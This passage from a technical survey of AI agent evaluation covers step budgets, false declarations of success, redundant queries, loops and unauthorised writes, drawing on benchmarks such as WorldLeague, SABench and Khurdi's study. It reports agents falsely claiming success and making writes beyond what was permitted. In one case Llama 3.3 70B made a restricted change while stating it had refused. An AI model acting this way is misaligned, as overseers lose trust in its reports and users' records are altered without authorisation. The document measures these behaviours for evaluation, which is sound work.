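Doubao's runs were short partly because it did less. In one of the five tasks, the agent had to reproduce the motion of doors, drawers and similar parts. Doubao moved 13 of 391 parts and scored 59.6, while Opus moved 255 and scored 63.7. The scoring rule measures distance from the correct position, so it deducts little when a part that should have moved a short way stays still. Lenient partial scoring can therefore make an agent that stops early look efficient.

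### Declaring success and running out

A tester needs the log's final entry to tell whether the agent or the step limit ended a run, because the run's length doesn't show this. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) reports both kinds of ending in WorldLeague, a benchmark of 60 simulated robot tasks. Eight models that take in images and text each attempted every task once, with a limit of 10 to 342 decisions depending on the task. A decision is one command to the robot, such as moving an arm or releasing an object.

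| Model | Declared success | Declarations that were correct | Ran out of budget | Median budget used before a false declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 36 | 13 | 24 | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 9 | 43 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 8 | 43 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51 | 5 | 9 | 96% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 9 | 2 | 51 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 | 2 | 4 | 94% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 55 | 1 | 5 | 19% |
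| Jev 1.14.0 | 38 | 1 | 22 | 15% |

Of 279 declarations of success, 41 were correct. Even that count overstates what the models achieved, because in one task the goal was already met at the start and all eight models got credit for changing nothing. Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev succeeded only on that task.

None of the 201 runs that exhausted the budget succeeded. The scoring rules explain part of this result, since some tasks require the robot to declare completion, and a robot that did everything else but ran out of decisions before declaring it would fail. This can't explain most of the failures, because 170 of the 201 runs earned no credit. The other 31 earned partial credit, and some of them might have succeeded with more decisions, but Zhou and colleagues didn't rerun them with a larger budget.

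Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev typically declared success falsely with more than 80% of the budget left, while DeepSeek did so with about 4% left. A long run can therefore end in a false report of success, so failures don't all divide into short runs that stop too soon and long runs that never finish. In the ClawForge averages, DeepSeek's false declarations would look much like runs that hit the limit.

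The difference in timing may arise partly because Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev can repeat a command up to eight times within one decision, while the other six models issue one movement at a time. Qwen's high figure is weak evidence of persistence, because 3,127 of its 4,440 decisions contained no valid command.

The same model can also leave a task equally incomplete whether it declares success or runs out of decisions. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol twice on one object-distribution task, once with its saved notes visible and once with them hidden. It declared success at decision 74 when it could see the notes and used all 94 decisions when it couldn't. Both runs satisfied three of the four placement checks. A single pair of runs can't establish that the notes caused the difference.

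Early stopping also occurs in WorldBench. Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed logs and classified 13.7% of them as premature termination, in which the agent satisfied the first of several checks and then ended the run. A higher step limit can't prevent these failures, because the agent stopped before reaching the existing limit.

### Shortening a log or rerunning the task

Running every task at five limits takes much more compute than running the tasks once at a high limit and counting how many runs had passed by step 10, step 20 and so on. The result is the curve $P(t)$ defined above. It equals the pass rate under a lower limit only if the agent would have acted the same way under that limit. This method can't extend the curve beyond the high limit, because runs still going at that point are censored.

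Even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, the tester has to define what counts as a pass at step $t$. Suppose an agent completes the work at step 12, checks it, and ends the run at step 16. Under a limit of 12, a program that grades the final state would pass this run, but a log that records only the last step would place the pass at step 16. An agent can also meet every check at step 12 and then damage something at step 14, so that it passes under a limit of 12 but fails under a limit of 14. To match a real rerun, the tester needs to save and grade the state after every step.

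Rerunning a test with a higher step limit also involves new random choices by the model, so the score can fall slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.6% in WorldBench with 40 steps and 49.5% with 50, a difference of one or two tasks. A curve calculated from one set of logs can't fall, because each task stays counted after its first success.

The two methods can disagree much more when the agent knows the limit. The printed WorldBench prompts number the agent's past steps but never state how many it may take, so shortened logs would probably have given nearly the same curve as the reruns. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that the limit had a large effect on behaviour. Their agents had a search tool and at most eight actions to answer questions that required combining facts from two articles. In some conditions, the researchers made the tool return irrelevant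 text. The basic prompt didn't mention the limit, while another stated it, showed a counter, and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

With this information, and a search tool that never worked, the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the last allowed action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit from eight actions to 16, the answers moved to the sixteenth action. The models made about twice as many tool calls but succeeded no more often. A tester who cut the 16-action logs off after eight actions would lose most of these answers and wrongly conclude that the models needed the larger limit, even though they did at least as well when run with a stated limit of eight.

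### Telling agents how much budget remains

Telling the agent its budget can still help. Zhang and colleagues compared the prompt that stated the budget with one that only allowed the agent to answer from memory. Averaged over six patterns of tool failure, stating the budget raised success by 4 to 12 percentage points for the four models tested. The agents received the stated limit, the counter and the warning together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

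The models gained because they answered before time ran out, and they were no better at recognising when to stop. Zhang and colleagues got a more stable result by changing the harness so that, after five consecutive results the agent itself judged useless, it could only give an answer. Success with the failing tool rose for every model, and the stopping point stayed the same when the budget doubled. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five such results on 284 questions. It answered one of these at that point without being forced, and got 114 right when the harness made it answer. In many of the runs that exhausted the budget, the model could therefore have answered correctly earlier.

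*W&D* (2026) takes a related approach in an online research system. A countdown shows the model how much budget remains, and at the turn limit a final message makes it answer with the information it has. This can help when only the answer is missing. It would not help in a ClawForge task where the agent still has to create a meeting or complete an old item, because a written answer does not carry out those actions.

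Some coding tests show agents how many steps they have used. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited agents to 120 commands and showed them the number used after each one, because without it they tended to use all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing. *CodeClash* (2025), in which models edit competing programs over several rounds, displays both the current step and the limit of 30, but some models still often use all 30 steps.

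The prompt's wording about the budget can also change how the agent works at each step. The tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows the agent how many calls it has used and has left for each tool, and begins with advice on how to act when the budget is high or low. Comparing runs with and without the tracker therefore measures the combined effect of the advice and the counts.

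*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses different prompts for step budgets and call budgets. The step-budget prompt tells the agent that a whole block of code counts as one step and that it should put several calls to an application in the same block. The call-budget prompt tells the agent not to look up the same information twice. An agent that follows the step-budget prompt could solve more tasks within ten steps while making as many calls as before, so a tester who states a step budget should also plot success against calls.

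## Repeated and uninformative queries

A query is redundant if the agent already had the answer and nothing since could have changed that answer. A log that shows the same command three times may therefore contain only one redundant query. To check whether an agent followed an instruction not to look up the same information twice, a tester has to look at everything that happened between the repeated calls.

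### A rule for finding redundant queries

The tester can take each read in the log and go through three steps:

1. Write the tool's name and arguments in a standard form, so that "10 March 2026" and "2026-03-10" count as the same date.
2. Find the most recent earlier read with the same form that returned an answer. A timeout isn't an answer, so a retry after one isn't redundant.
3. Check whether any write or outside event since that earlier read could have changed the answer. If none could, the read is redundant.

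In this invented log, the agent lists the same day's events three times:

| Step | Action | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List events for 10 March | Read | No events |
| 2 | Add "Berlin release sync", 10 March, 09:00 | Write | Event created |
| 3 | List events for 10 March | Read | "Berlin release sync", 09:00 |
| 4 | Create the handoff file | Write | File saved |
| 5 | List events for 10 March | Read | "Berlin release sync", 09:00 |

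Step 1 matches no earlier call. Step 3 matches step 1, but the agent added an event in between, so step 3 confirms the write. Step 5 matches step 3, and the only write since then created a file, which can't change the calendar, so step 5 is redundant. If the tester compared step 5 with step 1, they would wrongly count it as useful because the event was added between those two steps.

The third step of the rule requires knowing which writes can affect which reads. A tester who treats every write as relevant would not count step 5 as wasted, and so would undercount the waste. Ignoring writes leads to overcounting. *TVCACHE* (2026), which describes a cache of tool results meant to speed up agent training, gives the example of a coding agent that prints a file, patches it and prints it again. A cache that matched only the command would return the text from before the patch.

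Outside events matter less in a sealed test, where only the agent changes anything. On the live web, the tester has to decide how long to treat an answer as valid. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) evaluates a cache that reuses a fetched page for up to 10 minutes. That may be too long for a share price, but a page with an old court ruling can be reused for longer.

The agent must also still have the earlier answer. If the harness has summarised the early part of the run and dropped the calendar listing, the agent may have to read the calendar again to recover it.

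### Four ways to detect repetition

Published studies usually use something simpler than the full rule. Applied to the log above, the main methods give different results:

| Method | Step 3 (confirms a write) | Step 5 (redundant) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the call | Flags it | Flags it |
| Near match on call and result | Clears it | Flags it |
| Judge model | Depends on its instructions | Probably flags it |
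| Repeated return to the same state | Clears it | Clears it |

Exact matching is cheap and anyone can reproduce it, but it can't distinguish a check from a pointless repeat, and it misses rewordings.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) flags a call as a near match if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, its arguments have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with that call's, and its result has a similarity of at least 0.9 with some earlier result. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and "2025 real GDP growth Turkey" score 1. Changing the year to 2024 in one of them gives four shared words out of six, or 0.67, which is below the threshold. In a query of ten different words, though, changing only the year gives 9/11, or 0.82, so the rule would flag the new query unless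 its result differed enough from every earlier one.

Comparing results keeps step 3 from being flagged, because the calendar has changed since step 1. But if the write at step 2 had failed without an error message, step 3 would have returned "No events", as step 1 did, and would have been flagged as a near match even though it was the most useful check in the run.

A judge model can recognise that one call covers another even when the commands look different. Its verdict depends on how its instructions define waste and how much of the run it is given. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked their judge only whether two consecutive web searches about the same item were the same search reworded. Its answers were in substantial agreement with those of three human annotators. It classified 9% of 5,577 pairs as rewordings.

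### TIDE's loop ratio

The fourth method looks for an agent that keeps returning to the same state. *TIDE* defines a cycle as a stretch of actions that leaves a state at step $i$ and returns to it at step $j$, without visiting any state twice in between. An action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle becomes a loop when it immediately repeats the one before it. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}$ is the set of these repeats and $l_{ij}$ is one of them,

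$$\text{loop ratio} = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij}\in\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}} (j-i)}{\text{total actions}} .$$

Suppose an agent makes ten moves on a grid, and five of them are consecutive, identical attempts to walk through a wall. The first attempt doesn't count toward the loop ratio, because the agent may have learned something from it. The other four do, so the ratio is 40%.

The loop ratio can depend entirely on what counts as the same state. For example, an agent may alternate between reading its task list and its calendar without changing either. If the state is the contents of the environment, each read is a separate one-action cycle, and the loop ratio is zero because no read repeats the one just before it. If the state is the text the agent last saw, the two reads form a two-action cycle that repeats until the run ends. In text environments, *TIDE* treats two states as the same only if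 their text matches exactly. For screenshots, it requires a similarity score of at least 0.999.

Across 17 models and five environments, loop ratios ranged from 0 to 63.3%. The table shows the ratios for seven of the models on FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid, and on WebShop.

| Model | FrozenLake: loop ratio | FrozenLake: solved | WebShop: loop ratio | WebShop: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
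| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 6.0% | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 61.0% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 24.3% | 66.0% | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 62.0% | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 100% | 0.0% | 43.2% |

*TIDE* concludes that a low loop ratio is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. The strongest models have ratios near zero, but among the others the ratio predicts performance poorly. Phi-4 looped more than four times as much as Llama-3.1-8B on FrozenLake but solved more than five times as many tasks. Phi-4-reasoning looped far more than Phi-4 on WebShop and still solved more. Loops may mostly occur in runs that would have failed anyway, in which case removing them would save steps without adding passes. In the paper's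 table, the larger Qwen model looped more than the smaller one on FrozenLake, which contradicts the claim that larger models in a family consistently loop less.

### Repeats with other work in between

The loop ratio counts only immediate repetition, and many agents return to the same information much later. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *MEMTRACK*, tested this with 47 simulated workplace histories spread across Slack, a project tracker and a code repository. The agent answers several questions about each history without knowing in advance what the next one will be. A judge model marks a call as redundant if an earlier call was equivalent or already covered it, as when an agent fetches one ticket after listing all of them. (That is only waste if the list included the ticket's full text.)

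The judge marked between 20.6% and 24.0% of calls as redundant, and Deshpande and colleagues describe three patterns:

- The agent makes a general request, such as listing all tickets, and follows it with a more specific version, such as listing up to 100. The second call may still be useful if the first had a lower default limit.
- The agent returns to the same source after at least three turns of other work. One GPT-5 agent asked for unread Slack messages in its 11th and 23rd calls. In another run, the agent opened the same ticket in its 8th and 25th.
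- The agent widens its reading gradually, for instance by fetching the last 50 messages in a channel and then the last 100. Deshpande and colleagues consider this caution justified unless the increments are very small.

The redundancy rate is a weak indicator of which agent did better. Without extra memory tools, GPT-5 had a rate of 20.6% and answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 23.7% and answered 14.4% correctly. Memory tools didn't reduce GPT-5's rate, which was 21.4% with each of the two tools tested.

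An agent may also repeat a request because information about the first attempt never reached it. In one of Stojanovska's setups, a main agent sends search tasks to helper agents and sees only their final answers. If a website blocks a helper and the helper doesn't report it, the main agent may send the same request again, only for it to be blocked again. In this setup, the share of reworded searches rose from 8% to 19% for GPT-5 but changed little for the other three models.

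An agent's planning method can also affect how often it repeats calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that write a complete plan and revise it only when a call fails. They measured the share of tasks in which an agent repeated a call with identical arguments. In the HotpotQA rows, each task combines up to five questions.

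| Model and tasks | One call at a time | Whole plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA (database questions) | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA with weaker search | 66.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The repeats often followed a failed or empty call. In one run, Gemini searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the identical search again. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out the rest of the plan makes an agent reconsider its strategy, while an agent that chooses only the next call can just retry. The effect depends on the model, since two of the four rarely repeated a call in either mode.

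Repetition also had no consistent relation to accuracy. On GrailQA, Gemini was right 69.1% of the time when it chose one call at a time and 84.5% when it planned first. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 mini repeated itself on six times as many tasks when it chose one call at a time as when it planned first, but its accuracy was almost the same (59.3% against 60.5%).

### Removable calls in 221 runs

A broader definition of waste gives much higher estimates. Ye and colleagues collected 221 runs by two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on GAIA's general-assistant questions. They used another model, Qwen3.8-27B, to label each call that could be deleted outright or merged into a neighbouring one. It labelled at least one call removable in 183 runs (82.8%), and those runs averaged 5.7 removable calls. Overall, it labelled 68.0% of the calls removable. The larger model's runs contained removable calls only slightly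 less often than the smaller one's (80.2% against 85.7%).

"Removable" covers much more than redundant queries. Ye and colleagues group the waste into three forms:

| Form | Runs containing it, out of 183 | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add no relevant information | 166 (90.7%) | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 116 (63.4%) | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps | 76 (41.5%) | 73.7% |

Uninformative queries include irrelevant searches, continued checks of a fact the agent has already confirmed, and several small calls where one would do. This form is the most common. It is also the least harmful, because each such call uses a step but doesn't stop the agent from answering later. Repeated calls can be more harmful. In a separate set of runs by the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, 17.6% ended in at least three near-identical calls in a row. These loops often continue to the limit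 of 20 calls, and nearly all the runs that reached the limit gave a wrong answer.

An evidence gap is a useful clue that the agent never follows up. In one run, six sets of search results included a link to a World Bank table with the figures the agent needed. The agent never opened it and used all 20 calls without answering. Only five of those calls advanced the task. Missing the evidence is a more serious problem than the steps that the extra searches use up.

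These error rates don't show how much harm each form causes, because one run can contain all three and task difficulty confounds the comparison, as it does with step counts.

Ye and colleagues also compared the judge with their near-match rule on 7,964 calls from the 9-billion-parameter model and two versions of it trained to make fewer calls. The rule flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge marked 99.8% of these as removable. This is good evidence that the judge recognises obvious repeats, but weak evidence for the rest of its verdicts. The judge marked 61.0% of the original model's calls as removable. That is roughly 2,500 calls, nearly twice as many as the rule flagged across all three models. The calls that only the judge flagged have no comparable check.

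### Repetition from a faulty clicking component

A log full of repeated actions doesn't show which part of the agent caused them. GTA1, one of the desktop agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, uses a large model to decide what to do and a smaller model to turn an instruction such as "click the blue 'Open' button" into screen coordinates. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the plan was right but the smaller model kept choosing the wrong place to click. The repeated attempts made up 10% of all planning steps.

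One task was to make Bing the default search engine. The large model correctly decided to open the list of search engines in the settings, but its clicks kept landing near the browser's tab bar. Between steps 23 and 41, it noted several times that the screen still showed the same engines but continued with the same plan. That loop cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes. The run contained ten loops, which wasted 72 steps in total, and failed at the 100-step limit.

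Abhyankar and colleagues detected such loops automatically by comparing each step with the next on four points: the text of the plan, the text of the action, the position of the click (within 50 pixels) and the screenshot. They counted a loop if at least two of these matched. By this measure, 66% of the steps in failed runs of more than 50 steps were wasted. The agent escaped from 54% of the loops, changed its approach entirely in 37%, and reached the limit in 9%.

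The test is better at detecting repetition than at identifying its cause. An agent repeats its plan and action from step to step when its planner is stuck, but also when it is scrolling through a long list. The Bing run supports the diagnosis because a person can see that the plan was correct and the coordinates were wrong. The planner also contributed to the repetition, since it detected that nothing had changed and could have tried the keyboard.

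*TIDE*'s analysis of other desktop agents fits this explanation. In four of the five agents it compared, clicks made up about half or more of the actions in loops. A tester who saw only the repetition might replace the planner when the clicking model needed improvement.

### When a second look is worth a step

An agent that checks its work will sometimes repeat a read, and penalising every repeat could discourage such checks. A repeated read is easiest to justify after a write, because the write may have failed. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 runs of ten steps each, and the final write fails without an error message in five of them. In each of those five runs, one extra read would reveal the failure and two more steps would repair it.

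| | Passes | All steps | Steps per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 95 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Check after the write | 100 | 1,100 + 10 = 1,110 | 11.1 |

Checking removes every failure but raises the number of steps per pass. In this example, the check would lower steps per pass only if more than about 11% of the writes failed. As with Agents A and B, the better choice depends on how much harm a failure does. In 95 of the 100 runs the check finds no failed write, so a judge reading the log afterwards could call it removable.

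Hindsight can also make reasonable searches look redundant. If an agent looks for a contract in three folders and finds it in the third, someone who knows the answer can delete the first two searches, but the agent had no basis for skipping them. The judge that Ye and colleagues used to label those 7,964 calls had the reference answer and the whole run. *ET-Agent* (2026) also gives its judge the correct answer and counts a call as redundant if the agent didn't use the result later or if the call didn't contribute to the final answer. A search that rules out a wrong candidate could fail that test. A fairer judge would use only the log up to the call to decide whether the result could have changed what the agent did next.

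Some repeats are informative even when nothing has changed. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search in which each measurement is noisy, so a high reading may be luck. Retesting a promising candidate can therefore be better than trying a new one. Three of the five models they tested spent most of their budget on retests. On one simulated problem, another model retested too little and trusted single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy. An exact-match rule would flag every retest, including useful ones.

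### Checks that could reveal nothing

Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, removed this uncertainty with a task in which a check could not provide new information. The agent had to open a door with the right key. A register in the instructions showed which key currently worked, and the instructions specified that the state was fixed and that an inspection would only repeat the register. The agent could either open the door at once or inspect a key first.

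Yin ran 48 layouts of keys under four conditions, for 192 sessions with one DeepSeek model. In one condition, the task came first. In another, it followed a short unrelated exchange in which the user said that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood." The other two used four paragraphs about penguins, sent together in one and separately in the other. Everything else stayed the same within each layout.

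The agent inspected a key first in 14 of the 48 sessions without an earlier exchange and in none of the other 144. It opened the door in all 192. In every pair of sessions that differed only in the short exchange, it used the same key. Each inspection therefore added one call without changing which key the agent used or whether the door opened. In three of the 14 sessions, the agent had already named the working key before it inspected anything.

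The result suggests that a check isn't reliable evidence of caution, since a remark about penguins was enough to make the agent stop checking. Tool order also mattered in a follow-up with two working keys. The agent inspected first in nine of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in one of 12 when the opening tool was.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In a version with four doors, the agent made no inspections even without an earlier exchange. Yin's main planned comparison, between the short exchange and the four paragraphs sent together, found no difference because neither condition produced any inspections. The experiments don't measure the value of checks that can reveal a missing or outdated fact, as inspection apparently did in ClawForge's half-finished release tasks.

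In another follow-up, the agent failed some sessions because it tried to check its options. It had to choose a key, carry it and open a door that was either locked or unlocked. In 11 of 24 locked sessions and one of 24 unlocked sessions, it asked to inspect both keys at once. The test software allowed only one call per turn, so it rejected the request and ended the session. The agent passed all the other sessions, 13 with the locked door and 23 with the unlocked one. Because the rejected inspections never ran, a count of executed checks would be zero for both doors.

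## Changes to state that the task did not need

An unneeded read adds a step, but an unneeded write can also leave a second meeting on a calendar or charge a customer twice. A tester can count writes using the requests the agent sent, the changes the software made, or the difference between the first state and the last. These counts can differ, much as a count of executed checks left out the key inspections that Yin's software rejected.

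### Three counts for one calendar event

Suppose the agent in the Berlin task has some trouble booking the release meeting for 10 March:

| Step | Write request | Result | Requests sent | Writes carried out | Difference from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add event on "11 Mar" | Rejected, wrong date format | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | Add event on 2026-03-11 | Created | 2 | 1 | One new event |
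| 3 | Delete that event | Deleted | 3 | 2 | None |
| 4 | Add event on 2026-03-10 | Created | 4 | 3 | One new event |

The agent sent four requests and the calendar carried out three, but the net change was one event. A single request would have produced the same calendar.

If the agent had emailed the team after step 2 to say that the meeting was on 11 March, deleting the event would not have withdrawn the email. The agent could only have sent a correction, which is another write. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides effects into those that are reversible, those that are irreversible, and those that a later action can compensate for, as a refund does for a charge.

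They also separate a physical invocation, which is a request sent over the network, from a committed mutation, which is a lasting change made by the service. A third term, semantic effect, means the result the task asked for, such as notifying the engineer on call. The semantic effect is not the same as the net difference. For example, two identical notifications produce two committed mutations and two new records, although the task needed only one notification.

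Pysklo and colleagues compute a net difference by copying every table in the environment before and after the run. They then list the rows that the agent added, deleted, or changed while keeping the same identifier. If an agent deletes a meeting and recreates it with the same details, the calendar looks unchanged to a person. But if the service gives the new event a new identifier, the comparison shows one deletion and one addition, because it matches rows by identifier.

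### What the success checks read

A run that makes an extra write can still pass unless a check covers that write. Lai and colleagues check for duplicate tasks and meetings, so a run that creates a second Berlin meeting fails. Pysklo and colleagues penalize any change the task did not call for, except in fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. But their score depends only on the net change in state, so the four-request run above would score the same as a direct one.

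Other checks set a minimum number of times an effect must happen, but no maximum. In Li (2026), *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a run counts as a task success if each required effect happened at least as many times as required, even if a customer paid twice. Li reports a second, stricter measure that also fails any run with a duplicate effect, even one the agent later reversed, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

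The extra write may also be in a field that no check reads. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 customer-service and IT tasks and compared the whole database before and after each run. In the main task, the agent must not proceed with a planned IT change until an advisory board has approved it. The benchmark's own success checks read only two fields, to test whether an incident has been reopened and whether the planned change still has its original status.

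Three of the models made damaging changes in a total of 20 runs of this task, and 18 of those runs passed the success checks. In those 18, the agents had left the status alone and edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan. The share that passed depends heavily on the model. Across all seven models with damaging runs in the reported results for this task, 19 of 39 such runs passed, so the other four models account for only one pass in 19 runs. In the full set of released results, 21 of 58 damaging runs passed, and these were exactly the ones in which the agent left the status alone.

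A grader who read only the agents' messages would have made different mistakes. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the restricted change but wrote that it had refused.

Comparing the first and last states can miss a change that the agent reverses before it stops, as with the revoked token approvals in NFTBench. Khurdi points out that resetting a field does not supply the approval that the agent skipped. The number of damaging runs is also a poor measure of the amount of damage. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases that it should not have changed, but the run received the lowest severity rating because the rating depends on the worst single change, not the number of changes.

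Damage also varies from run to run. No model damaged the database in every run of any task. If an agent does damage with probability $p$ per run, the chance that $k$ independent runs all look clean is

$$(1-p)^k .$$

Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the main task, so $p$ is about 0.16. At that rate, a single test run would show no damage 84% of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage at intermediate rates, so these figures don't show how common damage is in ordinary work.

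### Unauthorised writes in 2,211 office runs

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models attempted each task once, with a limit of 16 steps. Each task contains one of four traps:

- **Ambiguity:** the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject.
- **Wrong target:** an older message or a look-alike from another sender sits beside the one that the agent should answer.
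- **Cascade:** the user asks the agent to move a meeting that has outside guests, and the agent may also send them invitations that nobody requested.
- **Overreach:** a customer's email has a linked internal ticket, and the agent may comment on the ticket when the user asked only for a reply.

Each task comes with a list of permitted writes. After a run, a program collects the successful writes that changed the state. It replays them on the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal, and separately flags any that are not on the list. The paper calls flagged writes collateral damage, although a write can be unauthorised without doing harm. Flagged writes also differ slightly from changes the task did not need, since a reply to the wrong person is flagged even if the task required a reply.

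The program found unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among runs that met the goal falls to 4.1% (60 of 1,477 runs, 95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

The large drop comes from the way SABench scores its 45 ambiguous tasks. The right response to these is to ask the user a question, so the list of permitted writes is empty and any write counts as a violation. The list of goal conditions is also empty, so every run meets the goal, even one in which the agent does nothing. Of the 252 runs that met the goal and contained an unauthorised write, 192 were attempts at ambiguous tasks. The 12.8% figure therefore mostly measures how often models guessed when the instructions told them to ask. Guessing is a fault, but 4.1% is the better estimate of how often an agent does the job and also changes something it shouldn't.

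The published percentages convert back into whole numbers of runs, and the results add up to the published totals:

| Model | Clear tasks completed (of 156) | Completed, with an unauthorised write | Not completed, with an unauthorised write | Ambiguous tasks with a write (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 137 | 19 | 6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 131 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 136 | 2 | 14 | 22 |
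| MiniMax M2.5 | 127 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 135 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 147 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 140 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 134 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 132 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 1,477 | 60 | 85 | 192 |

On the clear tasks, unauthorised writes were much more common in runs that missed the goal (85 of 239, or 36%) than in runs that met it. For example, an agent that answers the wrong email misses the goal and makes an unauthorised write. These runs already count as failures in the pass rate.

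GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often over all 201 tasks, at 88.1% and 87.6%. But GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%, about three times as many. The difference of 16.4 points has a 95% interval from 8.9 to 24.8, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. On the clear tasks that they completed, GPT-5.4 made such writes in one run and DeepSeek in 12, which is a larger ratio, but the counts are too small to estimate that ratio precisely. Qwen and DeepSeek together account for 31 of the 60 cases in that column.

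Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised writes, partly because it more often made no changes at all. In 17.3% of the clear tasks, the highest share of any model, it changed nothing, missed the goal and ended with a question. An agent that always asked would never make an unauthorised write, so testers also need the goal rate to interpret this measure.

### Who decides what the agent may change

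Each SABench task has a list of permitted writes, and reasonable people could disagree about what belongs on it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint about a timeout, and that reply is the only permitted write. Four of the 11 models also commented on the linked support ticket, which SABench counts as a violation. Some employers would want that comment, while others would object to an agent adding to their records unasked.

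The only general exception is that an agent may mark an email as read if it also replies to, forwards, moves, archives or deletes that email. For calendars and tickets, every write must be on the list.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports results under three looser rules. Forgiving a wider range of bookkeeping removes only 12 of the 421 unauthorised writes and leaves the overall rate at 15.2%. Forgiving any extra change to an object that the agent was allowed to change lowers the rate to 13.3%. Counting only writes that people outside the organisation can see halves it to 7.6%. The models rank similarly under all three rules, so SABench is better evidence of how models compare on overreach than of how often they overreach.

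Three people who hadn't worked on the benchmark also judged 106 possible writes without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with SABench on 72 of these. In all six disagreements, the majority would have allowed a write that SABench forbids, which suggests that its lists are somewhat too strict. The other 28 writes, more than a quarter of the sample, had no clear majority, so there was no settled human answer to compare with the benchmark's.

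Agents that ask for permission avoid many of these disputes but finish fewer tasks. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers instructed three models to ask before any write that would reach outsiders or change something the user hadn't named. The share of GPT-5.4's runs with an unauthorised write fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, while its goal rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. The drop in goal rate understates the loss, because 45 of the 115 tasks were ambiguous, and every run on those automatically counts as meeting the goal. On the other 70, its goal rate fell from about 93% to 66%. Nobody answered the models' requests in the test, whereas in real use some of those tasks would have continued after the user said yes.

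### Write requests in enterprise software

An agent that makes fewer write requests is not necessarily more careful, so a tester who counts them without a list of permitted writes can be misled. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) show this with an audit in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They tested agents on 729 tasks in three business platforms, ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Terminal agents wrote their own requests to the platform from a command line, while tool-calling agents chose from a fixed catalogue of operations. The audit covers more than 2,900 runs of each kind of agent, and both kinds used the same four models.

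| | Terminal agents | Tool-calling agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write requests per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Requests that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Tasks with two or more writes to the same address | 61.8% | 20.2% |
| Tasks solved, average of four models | 75.6% | 37.0% |

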